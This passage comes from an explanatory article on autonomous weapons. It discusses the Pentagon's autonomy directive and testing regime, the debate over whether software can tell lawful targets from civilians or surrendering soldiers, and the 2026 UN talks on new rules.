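- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
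- Testers must check the software again after changes, and may have to repeat other tests if the operating conditions change.
- Senior officials must review most weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before use.

The directive's wording on opponents is unusually demanding because it requires the weapon to withstand opponents who adapt. But it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or say how many countermeasures are enough. "Appropriate" human judgement is also flexible, since a person may exercise it by choosing the area, type of target and time limit, without approving each attack.

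Under the directive, if a person is supposed to choose the targets, a drone that loses contact must also not attack anything an operator hasn't already selected. In the example above, the drone would be allowed to continue towards the approved lorry but not to choose another. The software would still have to identify the approved lorry, so a tracking error could cause the drone to break the rule.

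The term used for a weapon determines which reviews apply to it. According to Just Security, people often confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons with "operator-supervised" ones. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon chooses its own targets but a person can stop it. Under jamming, an operator-supervised weapon continues without supervision, so testers have to treat it as fully autonomous for that part of the flight.

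Pentagon test offices describe testing as a series of layers. The framework of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office has four: tests of the AI model alone, of the model inside the complete system, of the people who use it, and of everything together in realistic operations. Official guidance also recommends continuing the tests after a weapon enters service. Continued testing is a sensible way to deal with an opponent who adapts, provided that new results can quickly lead to new limits on use.

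Retesting also takes staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46. Retesting each weapon whenever countermeasures change would give that office more work, so the cut makes the official answer less convincing.

Outsiders have little evidence of how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. Breaking Defense describes the 2023 additions, which include a flowchart for reviewers and a working group, as clarifications rather than major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of the waivers that let officials skip the senior review in urgent cases. It also noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

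### Whether testing can be enough

Supporters of autonomous weapons compare the weapons' behaviour with what soldiers would otherwise do. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The American investigation found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its list of protected sites. Nobody there noticed the match, though software could have compared the coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second.

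The same argument applies under jamming. If a drone can't attack after losing its link, its army may instead use unguided shells, which can't turn away if a bus appears. Software also doesn't fire out of fear, and it can apply the same rules on every flight. Supporters would add that many tricks cause harmless errors, such as a drone wasting its warhead on a wooden rocket launcher in an empty field. On this view, testers need to show that the drone rarely attacks anything protected, which doesn't require predicting every decoy. Commanders can make this easier to show by restricting the drone to places with few civilians and to distinctive targets such as radars or warships.

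That is a strong case for software that can veto an attack, and a reasonable case for some weapons that attack objects. The Kunduz example supports only the veto software, because comparing coordinates with a list is far simpler than choosing a target.

Critics answer that harmless errors lead to harmful ones. Suppose an army hides its lorries under farm tarpaulins, and the opponent's drones stop recognising them. The developers will want to retrain the software to attack covered lorries, but farmers use tarpaulins too. Each round of disguise makes military targets look more like civilian ones, so each round of retraining makes the drones more likely to attack civilians, and earlier tests will not have checked the new behaviour.

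The problem is worse when the targets are people. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who takes up arms may become one. The difference depends on what people are doing and intend to do, which is hard to judge from their appearance. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, following instructions that Ukraine published in 2022, but a human operator interpreted the gesture. If software always spared anyone with raised hands, fighters could raise their hands to get past the drone. If developers then made the software stricter about what counts as surrender, it would kill some people who were really surrendering.

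In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people and any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, place, duration and scale.

The public evidence supports the critics on attacks against people. No published test comes close to showing that software can recognise surrender or civilian status while an opponent tries to deceive it. People also misjudge both, but that would justify using the software only if someone had measured both error rates in the same conditions. The supporters have a much stronger case for attacks on radars at sea or in empty desert, but that case would no longer hold if an army began using the same weapon in a city.

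Ukraine has strong reasons to want weapons that jamming can't stop, but Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian rules still prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, wants Ukraine to change those rules.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discussed these weapons in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a conference of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so the conference couldn't authorise negotiations on a treaty.

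The UN arms conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the text will bind them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

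The experts will have to define their terms, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons. Verification between states will also be difficult, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other. An inspector would need access to the software and its test records, but armies have good reason to keep these secret, because opponents could use them to design better decoys.
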